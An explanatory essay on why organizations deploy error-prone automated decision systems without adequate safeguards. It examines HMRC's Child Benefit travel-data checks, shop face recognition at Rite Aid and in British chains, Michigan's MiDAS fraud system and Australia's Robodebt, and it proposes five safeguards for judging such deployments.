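# Why organizations deploy high-error AI systems without reasonable safeguards, and how to tell in advance

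## What is a high-error system, and what counts as a reasonable safeguard?

Many organizations use automated systems to pick out people or places, such as a face that resembles a known shoplifter's or a benefit claim that looks ineligible. Some use machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data, while others apply a simple rule written by an official. In October 2025, one such system at HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, picked out James Willis, from Devon in England. HMRC had matched claimants against travel data, and it concluded that Willis had moved abroad and stopped the Child Benefit for his two-year-old son. He had made a brief trip to Ireland for his sister's funeral. Restarting the payments could take up to ten weeks from the day HMRC received his documents, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as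 families impacted across the UK*.

HMRC made the same mistake with thousands of other families, which makes its matching exercise a high-error system, meaning an automated system whose mistakes harm many people, given the scale and purpose of its use. The definition depends more on consequences than on error rates, so a system that errs once in five hundred checks can qualify if it checks millions of people and penalizes everyone it flags. The deployer is the organization that uses the system, not the vendor or developer that supplies it. Deployers have repeatedly acted on the results of such systems without first measuring the errors or giving anyone the means to catch them. Explaining why requires looking at how organizations make decisions. So does identifying precursors, which are features of a planned deployment that an observer could see before launch and that make careless failure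 more likely.

### Counting the errors

A system either flags a case or does not, and the case either is or is not the kind it is meant to find. This gives four outcomes, shown here for a check for claimants who have moved abroad.

| | Claimant has moved abroad | Claimant still lives in the country |
|---|---|---|
| System flags the claim | True positive | False positive |
| System does not flag it | False negative | True negative |

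The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system flags. It equals false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives, the two cells in the right-hand column. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, or true positives divided by all flags, the total of the top row. The base rate is how common the thing sought is among everyone checked, or the total of the left-hand column divided by the total of the whole table.

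Figures for the HMRC exercise come from the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog. After a pilot, or limited trial, in 2024, HMRC began a rollout, the wider use that follows a pilot, and opened 23,794 enquiries among some 6.9 million families. The auditors estimated that 38% of the cases involved an ineligible claimant. In another 59%, about 14,000 families, HMRC either confirmed that the claimant was eligible or dropped the case after looking at employment records. So:

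False-positive rate ≈ 14,000 ÷ 6,900,000 ≈ 0.2%; precision ≈ 38%.

The first figure is rough, since it treats nearly all 6.9 million families as resident and every dropped case as genuine, but it is accurate enough to show that the two figures measure different things. An HMRC spokesperson told The Detail that the problem affected "a very small number of Child Benefit claimants", which is true and is roughly what the false-positive rate measures. An official deciding whether to stop a payment before asking any questions needs the precision, and by that measure HMRC was wrong more often than right. The two figures differ so much because the base rate was low. So few families had emigrated that a tiny fraction of the millions who had stayed outnumbered the emigrants HMRC caught. (Bayes' rule gives the exact relation.) The bottom row of the table is blank because HMRC did not investigate the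 families it had not flagged, so we can't tell how many emigrants it missed from these numbers.

### Five safeguards

A safeguard is a measure that prevents, catches or reverses errors before they do lasting harm. Five of them make a workable yardstick for a deployment, and regulators already ask for most of them. When the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its stores, the order proposed by the FTC required proof of accuracy before any new deployment, continued monitoring, written notice to the people affected, a complaint procedure, and a shutdown if inaccuracy put customers at risk. (Those were the terms of a settlement. The underlying allegations never went to trial.)

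1. Testing before launch on local data. The deployer measures errors on the people and records it will actually deal with. A vendor's figures from elsewhere may not carry over, as Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, show with a tool that US courts use in deciding whom to detain before trial. In some districts violent reoffending was more than ten times rarer than in the data behind the tool, so its risk thresholds led to the detention of too many people. The test must also cover the system that the deployer then launches. HMRC's pilot included a check of payroll records, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone received a letter. For the rollout HMRC dropped that check at the outset, and the matching reached back five years instead of twelve months. Of the enquiries HMRC opened in the pilot, 61% found an ineligible claimant, against the 38% of the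 rollout. Part of the drop may come from HMRC's later decision to accept proof of eligibility over the phone.

2. Review before a penalty. Human review means that a person examines a flagged case, with the time, information and authority to reject the flag. A reviewer who lacks any of these is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. European data protection law already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sets out. Passing a case to a human is not enough in itself. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a study of automated job interviews, makes the point about software that declines to score a doubtful candidate: unless someone has responsibility for the reassessment and a way to get more evidence, the doubt just moves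 to another desk. HMRC suspended payments first and asked afterwards. Since March 2026 it has given claimants a month to reply before it suspends anything.

3. Outcome tracking. The deployer records whether each flag turned out to be right and what it did about it. Without such records it cannot know its own precision. HMRC did count ineligible claimants and money saved, but it could not tell the National Audit Office how long eligible families had waited, on average, for their payments to resume.

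4. Notice and appeal. The person learns of the flag and has a usable way to get it reversed. HMRC sent letters, but travelers to most European countries received 14 pages with more than 70 questions. Appeals also cost money, and Wang and colleagues argue that an adequate appeals process eats into the efficiency for which the deployer bought the system. HMRC's experience supports them: it handled over 22,500 calls about fewer than 24,000 enquiries.

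5. A rule for stopping. Before launch the deployer settles what level of error or complaint will halt the system, and who has the power to halt it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) separates abandonment, a decision from above to discontinue a harmful system, from repair, and finds that pressure from below usually brings it about. A rule fixed in advance makes the decision depend less on how loudly people complain. HMRC paused new enquiries at the end of October 2025, by which time calls had risen and the press had taken up the story. It restarted them in March 2026, at first with a cap of 50 a week.

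### What "reasonable" means

No deployer can remove every error, and neither law nor engineering practice demands it. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand gave the classic legal formula, under which a party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. L includes losses to anyone, so a deployer has to count the losses of the people it flags. US consumer law strikes a similar balance, treating a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applies this standard to AI products sold untested, where the cost of testing has to be weighed against the harm it would have prevented.

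Engineers also match safeguards to risk. Functional-safety standards for systems such as car brakes and chemical plants require designers to list the ways a system can fail, rate each by severity and likelihood, and apply stricter measures to those with higher ratings. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts one such method to AI. Besides data and models, its list of causes includes automation bias and unclear escalation paths, which affect whether anyone detects and contains a technical fault. British safety law requires more precaution than Hand did, because an employer may omit a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

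On either standard, a safeguard is reasonable when it is in proportion to the harm that a deployer could foresee and to the cost of preventing it. Much depends on what the deployer could foresee, because almost any failure looks avoidable afterwards. HMRC's payroll check meets this test, and that judgment relies little on hindsight. HMRC knew that the travel data recorded intended journeys, some of which never happened. In its own equality assessment, it expected eligible families to lose payments, though it considered the burden on them small. The check already existed, and HMRC dropped it mainly because temporary staff had replaced the experienced staff who could run it. HMRC also expected a return of £14 for every pound spent, when the government usually looks for at least £3, which suggests that it could have afforded much more checking.

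### The assumption that deployed systems work

Raji and colleagues argue that critics and policymakers in the AI ethics debate discussed whether an algorithm was fair or aligned with human values while assuming that it worked, which it often did not. They call this assumption the fallacy of AI functionality. It directs attention to remedies for powerful technology when the case may call for ordinary remedies for a defective product, such as consumer protection law.

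To show how systems fail, the researchers started from a public register of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, then tagged and regrouped the causes until four classes remained:

- Impossible tasks, which no engineering could rescue, because the idea makes no sense or because the data it would need do not exist. A likely example is hiring software that rates personality from a 30-second video. In Murray, in *How to spot real value in AI*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes tests in which adding a bookshelf to the background changed the scores radically.
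- Engineering failures, in design, in implementation or through missing safety features. A missing route of appeal counts as a missing safety feature.
- Post-deployment failures, which appear when a system meets changed conditions, deliberate attack or uses that nobody anticipated.
- Communication failures, in which a vendor or deployer overstates or misrepresents what the system can do.

One system can fall into several classes. The health software company Epic claimed that its sepsis prediction tool scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues report that a 2021 study measured 0.63. The gap could be a post-deployment failure, a communication failure, or both. The register lists publicized problems and doesn't count the systems that worked, so the taxonomy can show how systems fail but not how often.

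Researchers have since applied the idea to newer technology. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which Raji helped write, has a separate section on product functionality among the risks of general-purpose AI. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts 1,593 records of AI agent failures into 65 types. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions in software or on the web.

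Two other extensions are more useful for telling in advance. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating, before anyone writes code, how well a system must perform to be useful and safe, and how well it realistically can perform. Moderately accurate speech recognition is good enough for a voicemail but not for a court transcript. The team drew its risk factors from 774 cases, 261 of them harmful, and tried the method on six. Because the team used systems whose records were already public, the trial does not yet show that the method can predict outcomes. Wang and colleagues go further, arguing that any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future, and then acts on the prediction, is illegitimate by default until its developer shows how it avoids seven common flaws. They base this on eight applications that they picked for their impact, so the flaws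 may be less common in less consequential systems.

One objection is that malfunction is the wrong worry. Narayanan himself says that face recognition does harm partly because it now works very well. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) likewise describes tensions in government AI that involve no malfunction and are likely to grow as systems improve. Blix and Glimmer go further in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, arguing that where an institution wants to frighten people or deport more of them, false positives serve its purpose, and calling them errors misses the point. A useful sign of this, they say, is that the institution declines to correct a mistake once it knows of it. HMRC apologized and changed its process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, so carelessness explains its case better than design does,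 though that will not be true of every case.

In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, Inzlicht complains that critics compare AI with perfection when they should compare it with the tired and inconsistent people who would otherwise decide. That is fair, and it strengthens the case for measurement, because the comparison requires error rates for both. HMRC had such a benchmark, since its other Child Benefit checks found an ineligible claimant in 50% of enquiries. The pilot beat that figure, but the rollout fell well short of it.

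### Why simple rules belong here

Judging by the auditors' account, HMRC's exercise involved no machine learning. The Home Office matched airline records against a list of claimants and passed on those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, still counts this as AI because the system tracks and flags people automatically, which stretches the term. A better reason for including such systems appears in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), which uses "AI" loosely for any of these technologies and points out that whenever a system makes decisions, some organization decided to use it for that task.

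That decision can go wrong in the same way whether the software is a set of simple rules or a neural network. The National Audit Office traced HMRC's trouble to the lack of a single responsible owner, changes that operational staff agreed without much challenge, and the absence of a formal risk assessment. Simple rules make the organizational failure easier to see, because the deployer cannot claim that the system was too opaque to understand. People who fly out of Northern Ireland and come home through Dublin and over the land border leave no return flight in the records. Anyone who read the rule and knew the local geography could have predicted that it would flag them.

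## What went wrong when shops used face recognition to spot thieves?

HMRC compared written records using a rule that anyone could read, but shops that use face recognition compare pictures. No two pictures of a person are identical, so someone has to decide how much difference to allow. Shops usually compare their customers with a watchlist, a database of people they want to keep out or watch. The process has six steps.

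1. Enrollment. An employee adds a suspected thief to the watchlist, with a picture that often comes from a security camera or a phone. This is the enrollment image.
2. Capture. Cameras photograph everyone who comes in. Each of these pictures is a live image.
3. Comparison. In modern systems a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers. It has learned from many photographs to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person. The software compares the live image's list with every list on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. A common score treats the two lists as vectors a and b and takes the cosine of the angle between them, s = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|), which is close to 1 for two good pictures of one person.
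4. Threshold. The deployer, often with the vendor's advice, sets the score above which a pair counts as a match. A high threshold misses more thieves, and a low one flags more innocent people.
5. Alert. When a pair scores above the threshold, the software sends a message to staff, normally with both pictures.
6. Action. Someone on the shop floor compares the pictures with the customer and decides whether to watch, approach or eject that person.

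Face recognition in shops can harm innocent customers in at least three ways. An employee may add someone who stole nothing to the watchlist, the software may wrongly match a customer to a thief on the list, or staff may receive a correct alert and approach the wrong person. Only the wrong match is a software error, so testing the software alone would miss the other problems.

A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts. Suppose the software has a probability f of wrongly matching an innocent customer to any one enrollment image. With N images on the watchlist, the chance of at least one false alert per visit is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is roughly N × f when the result is small. If f is one in ten million and the watchlist holds 30,000 images, the chance is 0.3%, or about three false alerts per thousand visits. Doubling the watchlist roughly doubles the false alerts, but it is unlikely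 to double the number of thieves caught in a given shop if the new enrollments come from other cities. The formula underestimates the false alerts because it treats all images as equally prone to error, and a blurred picture can resemble many people.

### Rite Aid, 2012 to 2020

The most detailed record of a shop using face recognition to spot thieves is the complaint that the FTC filed against Rite Aid in federal court in December 2023. The pharmacy chain had used the technology from 2012 until July 2020. No court has tried the FTC's allegations, but many of the figures are based on data that Rite Aid's own system and employees generated in the last eight months of use.

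The FTC alleges that Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The watchlist grew to at least tens of thousands of people, and Rite Aid generally kept their images indefinitely. Staff took the pictures from security footage and phones, and sometimes photographed a driver's license or a video monitor. Rite Aid's written image standards called for even lighting, both ears in view and no glasses. But one employee told a vendor that most of the enrolled images from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because much of the crime happened at night, when the cameras performed worst. A longer watchlist and poorer pictures each raise the number of false alerts.

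Rite Aid, in consultation with its vendors, chose the similarity score needed to trigger an alert. Employees then received alerts on their phones with the two matched pictures and an instruction, but generally without the score, so they could not tell a near-certain match from one that had barely cleared the threshold. For most enrollments the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Rite Aid told employees to call out the name on file before asking anyone to leave. But by July 2020 most enrollments had no name, and employees recorded thousands of cases where they had asked someone to leave because of a match to a nameless entry.

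Rite Aid's employee training was supposed to last an hour or two, but the company rarely checked that anyone had received it. According to the FTC, the training mostly covered how to operate the websites and apps and never covered how to compare two faces. Even when employees were supposed only to observe a customer or offer service after an alert, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than they recorded observing.

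Rite Aid first piloted face recognition in a small number of stores, but it did not measure how often the alerts were wrong. A New Zealand supermarket group later did measure this in its own trial. Rite Aid had also not asked its first vendor for any test results, even though the contract disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. After the pilot, an internal presentation in favor of expansion listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance", which is a risk to the company. Rite Aid could easily have foreseen the danger to a customer matched by mistake, since it had told employees to call the police over some matches. When it switched to a second vendor, it again sought no evidence of accuracy, although the FTC alleges that by then it knew or should have known that the first system had produced many false alerts.

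The first system had no way to record whether an alert was correct. The second let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match", and company policy required them to record an outcome for every alert, but they left about two thirds unresolved between December 2019 and July 2020. They still recorded thousands of false positives in those months.

Many of the errors could be detected from the locations of the alerts, without comparing faces. More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. More than 2,000 came so soon after a distant alert for the same enrollment that one person could not plausibly have caused both. A single enrollment set off over 900 alerts in five days across more than 130 stores, and employees at several of those stores acted on the match, for example by asking customers to leave.

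In May 2020, Rite Aid employees in the Bronx uploaded an image that produced over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and every time it was "Bad Match". The image stayed in use. It was one of tens of thousands, yet it accounted for nearly 5% of the chain's alerts in that period. A weekly list of the images that triggered the most alerts would have exposed it with almost no effort. Managers had warning that this could happen. A Rite Aid executive told the vendor that another image, uploaded earlier the same day with an instruction to contact the police, had already caused "dozens of false alerts".

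Too many alerts were unresolved to calculate the system's precision from this evidence. Some of the distant alerts may have been correct, since thieves travel, and the FTC picked striking examples. But Rite Aid could not calculate the precision either, and it kept telling employees to confront people.

Rite Aid employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match, and her mother told the company that she had missed work because her daughter was so distraught. In another case, the software matched a Black woman to an image that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they noticed the mistake. A glance at the two pictures would have prevented this, which suggests that employees sometimes acted without looking. Rite Aid did not tell customers that it used face recognition and instructed employees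 not to reveal it, so people who were wrongly accused could not know what to contest.

These burdens fell more heavily on areas where white people were not the largest group. Such areas had about 20% of Rite Aid's stores but about 60% of its stores with face recognition. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were also significantly more likely to have low scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid never checked whether its error rates differed by race or sex.

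Rite Aid replied that it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations. It said the program was a pilot in a limited number of stores and that it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began. The store numbers give some support to the claim that the program was limited. One image set off alerts in 130 stores, a majority of those with the technology, so the total was probably below 300. But the FTC describes a pilot followed by an expansion, and the program ran for almost eight years without measuring its errors, so it did not serve the purpose of a pilot.

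### British shops, 2025 and 2026

Facewatch, a London firm, is the dominant supplier in Britain and provides face recognition to more than 125 retailers. Its subscribers share a national watchlist, so a shop can receive an alert about someone a different company added. Facewatch counted 516,739 alerts in 2025, up from 252,943 the year before, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch FRT records twice as many UK retail alerts in 2025*.

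The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), told the media in April 2025 that retailers have a legitimate interest in using face recognition to prevent crime, according to Biometric Update's *Privacy regulators weigh in as retailers turn to FRT to fight shoplifting*. But in a 2023 letter to Facewatch, it said the firm had failed to balance its own and its subscribers' interests against people's rights, and listed breaches of several data protection rules. The ICO imposed no penalty, because Facewatch gave assurances and accepted its advice, but it warned that further incidents could lead to enforcement.

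*Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* (Shipton, 2026) quotes that letter and describes one such incident. In April 2025 an employee of the discount chain B&M in Cardiff stopped Byron Long, 66, in front of other customers and told him he was barred as a thief. Someone had added him to the watchlist on an accusation of stealing goods worth £75 on an earlier visit. Long eventually obtained the security footage of that visit, which showed him paying for £7 worth of cat treats. B&M apologized and offered a £25 voucher, which he refused. Facewatch answered that the authorized users who submit incidents must confirm their accuracy, and that it had suspended the user responsible. It had relied on the accuser to confirm the accusation, even though B&M had footage that would have cleared Long before he was added to the watchlist. By February 2026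 the ICO was seeking information from both companies.

Danielle Horan had a similar experience at Home Bargains in Greater Manchester. According to Asian Trader's *Woman faces humiliation as falsely marked as shoplifter*, staff escorted her out of two branches without explanation, and she later learned that her profile was on the watchlist over an alleged theft of about £10 worth of goods. Facewatch said that its face recognition was not at fault and blamed human error in the store. Some false entries may be deliberate. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) reports that a former security guard at a shop using Facewatch alleged that shops had listed innocent people for "malicious reasons". This is one person's claim, published by a group that campaigns against the technology, but nothing in the matching process would catch a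 malicious entry, and more accurate face recognition would flag the victim more reliably.

Early in 2026, staff at the Sainsbury's supermarket in Elephant and Castle, London, mistook Warren Rajah, 42, for someone on the facial recognition watchlist. They took his shopping and asked him to leave, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s slammed after facial recognition error mistook customer for offender*. Sainsbury's apologized and offered him a £75 voucher. The chain kept expanding the system, from trials in two stores to live use in 55 by July, and planned to add up to 150 more stores before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026).

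On August 6, two managers at Sainsbury's East Dulwich store told Matt Arnold, 46, to leave while he was waiting at a self-service checkout for approval to buy alcohol. He had already scanned his loyalty card. Sainsbury's suspended its face recognition system only in that store, Asian Trader reported. On October 24, two employees at the Canada Water store asked Oleh Sinkevych, 44, to leave and refused to tell him why. On November 7, several guards escorted Monia Indge, a 58-year-old former teacher with terminal cancer, out of the Bromley store, and staff told her she was banned for life. Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) describes the last two cases, drawing on interviews that Sinkevych and Indge gave to The Guardian.

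### The "human error" defense

Sainsbury's and Facewatch have given similar explanations each time. After the Rajah case, Asian Trader's *Debate heats up over facial tech as innocent shopper left humiliated* reported that both companies attributed the incident to staff. After the Arnold case, Facewatch said its technology was "not at fault", and Sainsbury's cited "human error". Sainsbury's also said that the system is 99.98% accurate and that a trained manager must review each potential match, according to Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026).

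This claim may well be correct about the software. It relies on the companies' own account of what their alerts showed, but it fits the known facts. Indge's case differs in this way from Rite Aid's, where the software matched strangers to watchlist entries thousands of times, so it is not good evidence that face recognition can't tell two people apart.

Whether the software or the staff made the mistake hardly matters to the customer who is approached, and it should not matter much in judging the deployment either. By the companies' own account, staff approached these customers because they had received an alert that a listed offender was in the shop. The alert exists only to make an employee act, so the employee's response is part of the system that Sainsbury's chose to install. The company evidently thought so too, since it made a manager's review part of the procedure and cited that review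 in its defense. If the review is a safeguard, the deployer is responsible when it fails.

A little arithmetic shows how far the accuracy of the software can be from the accuracy of the whole. Suppose that 2% of alerts concern people who should never have been enrolled, that the software identifies the right person in 99.98% of alerts (a generous reading of the advertised figure), and that staff approach the wrong customer 2% of the time. The share of confrontations that involve a real offender is then about

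0.98 × 0.9998 × 0.98 ≈ 0.96,

so one in 25 people confronted is innocent. Perfect software would barely change the result. The two 2% figures are invented, because neither company has given a figure for either kind of mistake in answering these complaints, and a deployer would need both before it could say how often its process accuses the wrong person.

The defense is also weaker when employees in four stores of the same chain mix up customers within a year, because the company can then expect it to happen again and has reason to change the procedure. The change could be simple. An alert normally includes a picture taken moments earlier, so a second employee could compare the clothes in it with the customer's before anyone speaks to them. Staff could also tell the customer what the problem is and listen to the answer.

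Sinkevych said the software led staff to "switch off their own judgement", a fair lay description of automation bias. His impression from one encounter doesn't prove this. But if he is right, calling the result human error misstates the causes, because the alert helped cause the error.

Facewatch has since partly moved toward this view. After the October and November cases, it maintained that the system had "correctly flagged the individuals it was looking for". But it also called the human check an important safeguard and said "we share responsibility" for making sure it works every time. Sainsbury's apologized to Indge ten days after the incident and again acknowledged human error.

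A watchlist makes an individual mistake worse in two ways. First, a guard's unfounded suspicion normally ends at the exit, while a false enrollment can follow a person from shop to shop, as Horan found at her second branch. Second, the accused have to clear their names with a company they may never have heard of. Staff directed Indge to a QR code on a poster, which led to Facewatch's website, and she spent several days seeking answers from the two companies. Rajah was never on the watchlist, but to prove this he had to send Facewatch a photograph and a copy of his passport, according to Eastern Eye's *Sainsbury's wrongly ejects shopper over facial recognition error*. A well-run watchlist might still lead to fewer false accusations than guards acting on their own suspicions. Guards accused innocent people long before they had cameras to help them, and B&M told Long that challenging suspected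 thieves is "an extremely difficult task" and that its staff do not always get it right.

No one knows how common such cases are. By June 2025 more than 35 people had contacted Big Brother Watch after face recognition wrongly flagged them, according to the group's *Woman falsely accused of theft in a Home Bargains store* (2025). In May 2026 it reported 21 cases over the past year from shops alone. Those 21 include only people who realized what had happened, knew of the group and contacted it, so the error rate they imply, about one in 25,000 of the half a million alerts a year, may be too low. The number of alerts doesn't measure success either, because it includes false alerts. This evidence is not enough to tell whether the Facewatch deployments are high-error systems, as Rite Aid's plainly was if the FTC is right.

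Mistaken matches may soon have worse consequences. In July 2026 Facewatch was preparing to notify the police about four seconds after a flagged person enters a shop, according to *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026). That is hardly enough time for an employee to take out a phone and compare two faces. Unless someone else checks the match, officers could be on their way to a customer before anyone has looked at the pictures.

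## How did benefits agencies accuse so many innocent people?

A benefits agency can stop a family's income, demand years of payments back and take the money from wages or tax refunds. Agencies in Michigan, Australia, the Netherlands and Britain did some or all of this to large numbers of people who had done nothing wrong. Only the Dutch agency used machine learning. The other three looked for mismatches between two sets of records, which is a sensible way to find leads because people sometimes fail to report facts that affect their benefits. Most of the harm came afterwards, when an agency treated a lead as a finding and left the claimant to disprove it.

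### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, on October 1, 2013. It applied if-then rules that officials and contractors had written. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), an order from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes these rules in detail. The judge refused to let five claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected, but found strong evidence that the system denied people basic due process. A fraud case could pass through five stages without anyone at the agency looking at it.

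1. Matching. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported for each quarter with the weeks in which a person had drawn benefits. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, the software divided the quarter's total by 13.
2. Flagging. Wages and benefits in the same quarter counted as possible fraud, although anyone who loses a job in the middle of a quarter will quite properly have both.
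3. Questionnaire. MiDAS asked the claimant two questions: whether they had intentionally given false information, and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question came with eight possible answers.
4. Finding. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days (14 for those who used paper mail), MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if the claimant chose "I needed the money", or answered that someone else had filed or certified the claim, even if they had denied any intent to deceive in the first question.
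5. Collection. The claimant had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of twice the amount, or four times if it was $500 or more, with interest of 1% a month. If there was no appeal within 30 days, the agency could seize tax refunds and then wages.

Under Michigan law, fraud required an intentional misrepresentation, but MiDAS could not determine anyone's intent. At the fourth stage, it treated a failure to reply as an admission of intent. But MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so many of the people it wrote to no longer drew benefits and had little reason to check their accounts with the agency. The emails notified them of correspondence but did not mention fraud. When the post office returned letters as undeliverable, MiDAS kept writing to the same addresses. Inspectors from the US Department of Labor found that most of the fraud cases they examined had been decided automatically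 because nobody had returned the questionnaire. When agency examiners later reviewed the findings that depended on a failure to reply, they overturned every one.

Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, did not answer a questionnaire posted to her online account. The agency told her to repay $7,095 and added a penalty of $28,380. Someone had opened her account 22 times while the questionnaire was there, and she admitted deleting the agency's emails, but not reading mail isn't fraud. The agency eventually reversed its fraud finding.

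Replying did not always help either. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, reports that administrative judges found cases where claimants had sent in the right information and MiDAS had not used it. Some of the information was lost in the move from a 30-year-old mainframe, and some had arrived by fax and was stored in a filing system that MiDAS could not read. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had truthfully reported quitting his job, and an agency representative conceded at his hearing that he had committed no fraud. The agency would neither confirm nor deny a general problem with importing data, so it is unclear how many of the false findings came from lost records.

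The best-known figure about MiDAS, its 93% error rate, comes from a first review in which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency re-examined 22,427 findings and reversed 20,965 of them. That review covered only some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. The reviewed cases were also the most likely to be wrong, because the remaining cases had involved agency staff and some contact with the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017).

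The full review ended in August 2017. It covered 62,784 findings against 49,910 people, and the agency reversed 43,928 of those findings, or 70%, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. The reversal rate was 85% where the computer had decided alone and 44% where it had passed the case to an investigator. Accounts that give 93% as the whole system's error rate, such as Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, therefore overstate it.

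The 70% figure leaves out 4,955 cases that claimants had already taken through the appeals process (Michigan Public, 2017). Adding them brings the total to 67,739, one short of the 67,740 "individuals" on a list that the state gave the court, so that list probably counts cases, not people. A reversal also doesn't prove innocence, because the agency withdrew findings that it could not support, and some of the people who never replied may well have cheated. Still, by the agency's own later judgment, the precision of MiDAS fraud findings that nobody appealed was about 30%, which is very low for a finding that carries a fourfold penalty and can lead to prosecution.

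The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, four months after claimants sued. It kept MiDAS but had trained staff make each fraud decision. It later dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*. As of May 2017, the agency owed money in only 13% of the cases it had reversed. It often owed nothing because it had not collected any of the penalty, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In January 2024, a state court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people who had lost more than the refunds covered. Some had lost their homes, Carr reports.

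### Robodebt and income averaging

Dividing a quarter's wages by 13 was one of several faults in MiDAS. The same kind of averaging was central to Robodebt, the automated system that Australia's federal government used between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid.

Australian law bases many benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, and claimants report this amount every fortnight. The tax office held only totals for longer periods. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, it inferred that the person had hidden income.

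A casual worker might stay with one employer all year and earn A$26,000, all of it in 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. In the other 13, she might claim benefits and correctly report that she earned nothing.

| | 13 fortnights at work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Error | −A$1,000 | +A$1,000 |

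The system treats A$13,000 as income she hid. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and the income test reduces it by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. She had no income, so she was entitled to the full A$500. If she had earned the A$1,000 a fortnight that the system wrongly attributes to her, she would have been entitled to 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$75. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight and bills her A$5,525 for the 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

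In general, the error in fortnight t is

e_t = Y/n − y_t,

where Y is the total income, n the number of fortnights and y_t what the person really earned in that fortnight. The errors add up to zero, so averaging gets the yearly total right, which may be why it looked harmless. But the positive errors fall in the fortnights with the least work, when people need benefits most, and the negative ones fall when they claim little or nothing. An underestimate in a fortnight without benefits earns the claimant no credit, so the two do not cancel out. The method is accurate only for people whose earnings hardly vary.

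Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analyzed government data for the royal commission into Robodebt and found that among the people the scheme checked, almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. In an article for Austaxpolicy, he adds that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He also notes that since 1980 Australia had changed its social security law more than 20 times to encourage claimants to take part-time and casual work, a working pattern that Robodebt then treated as a sign of dishonesty.

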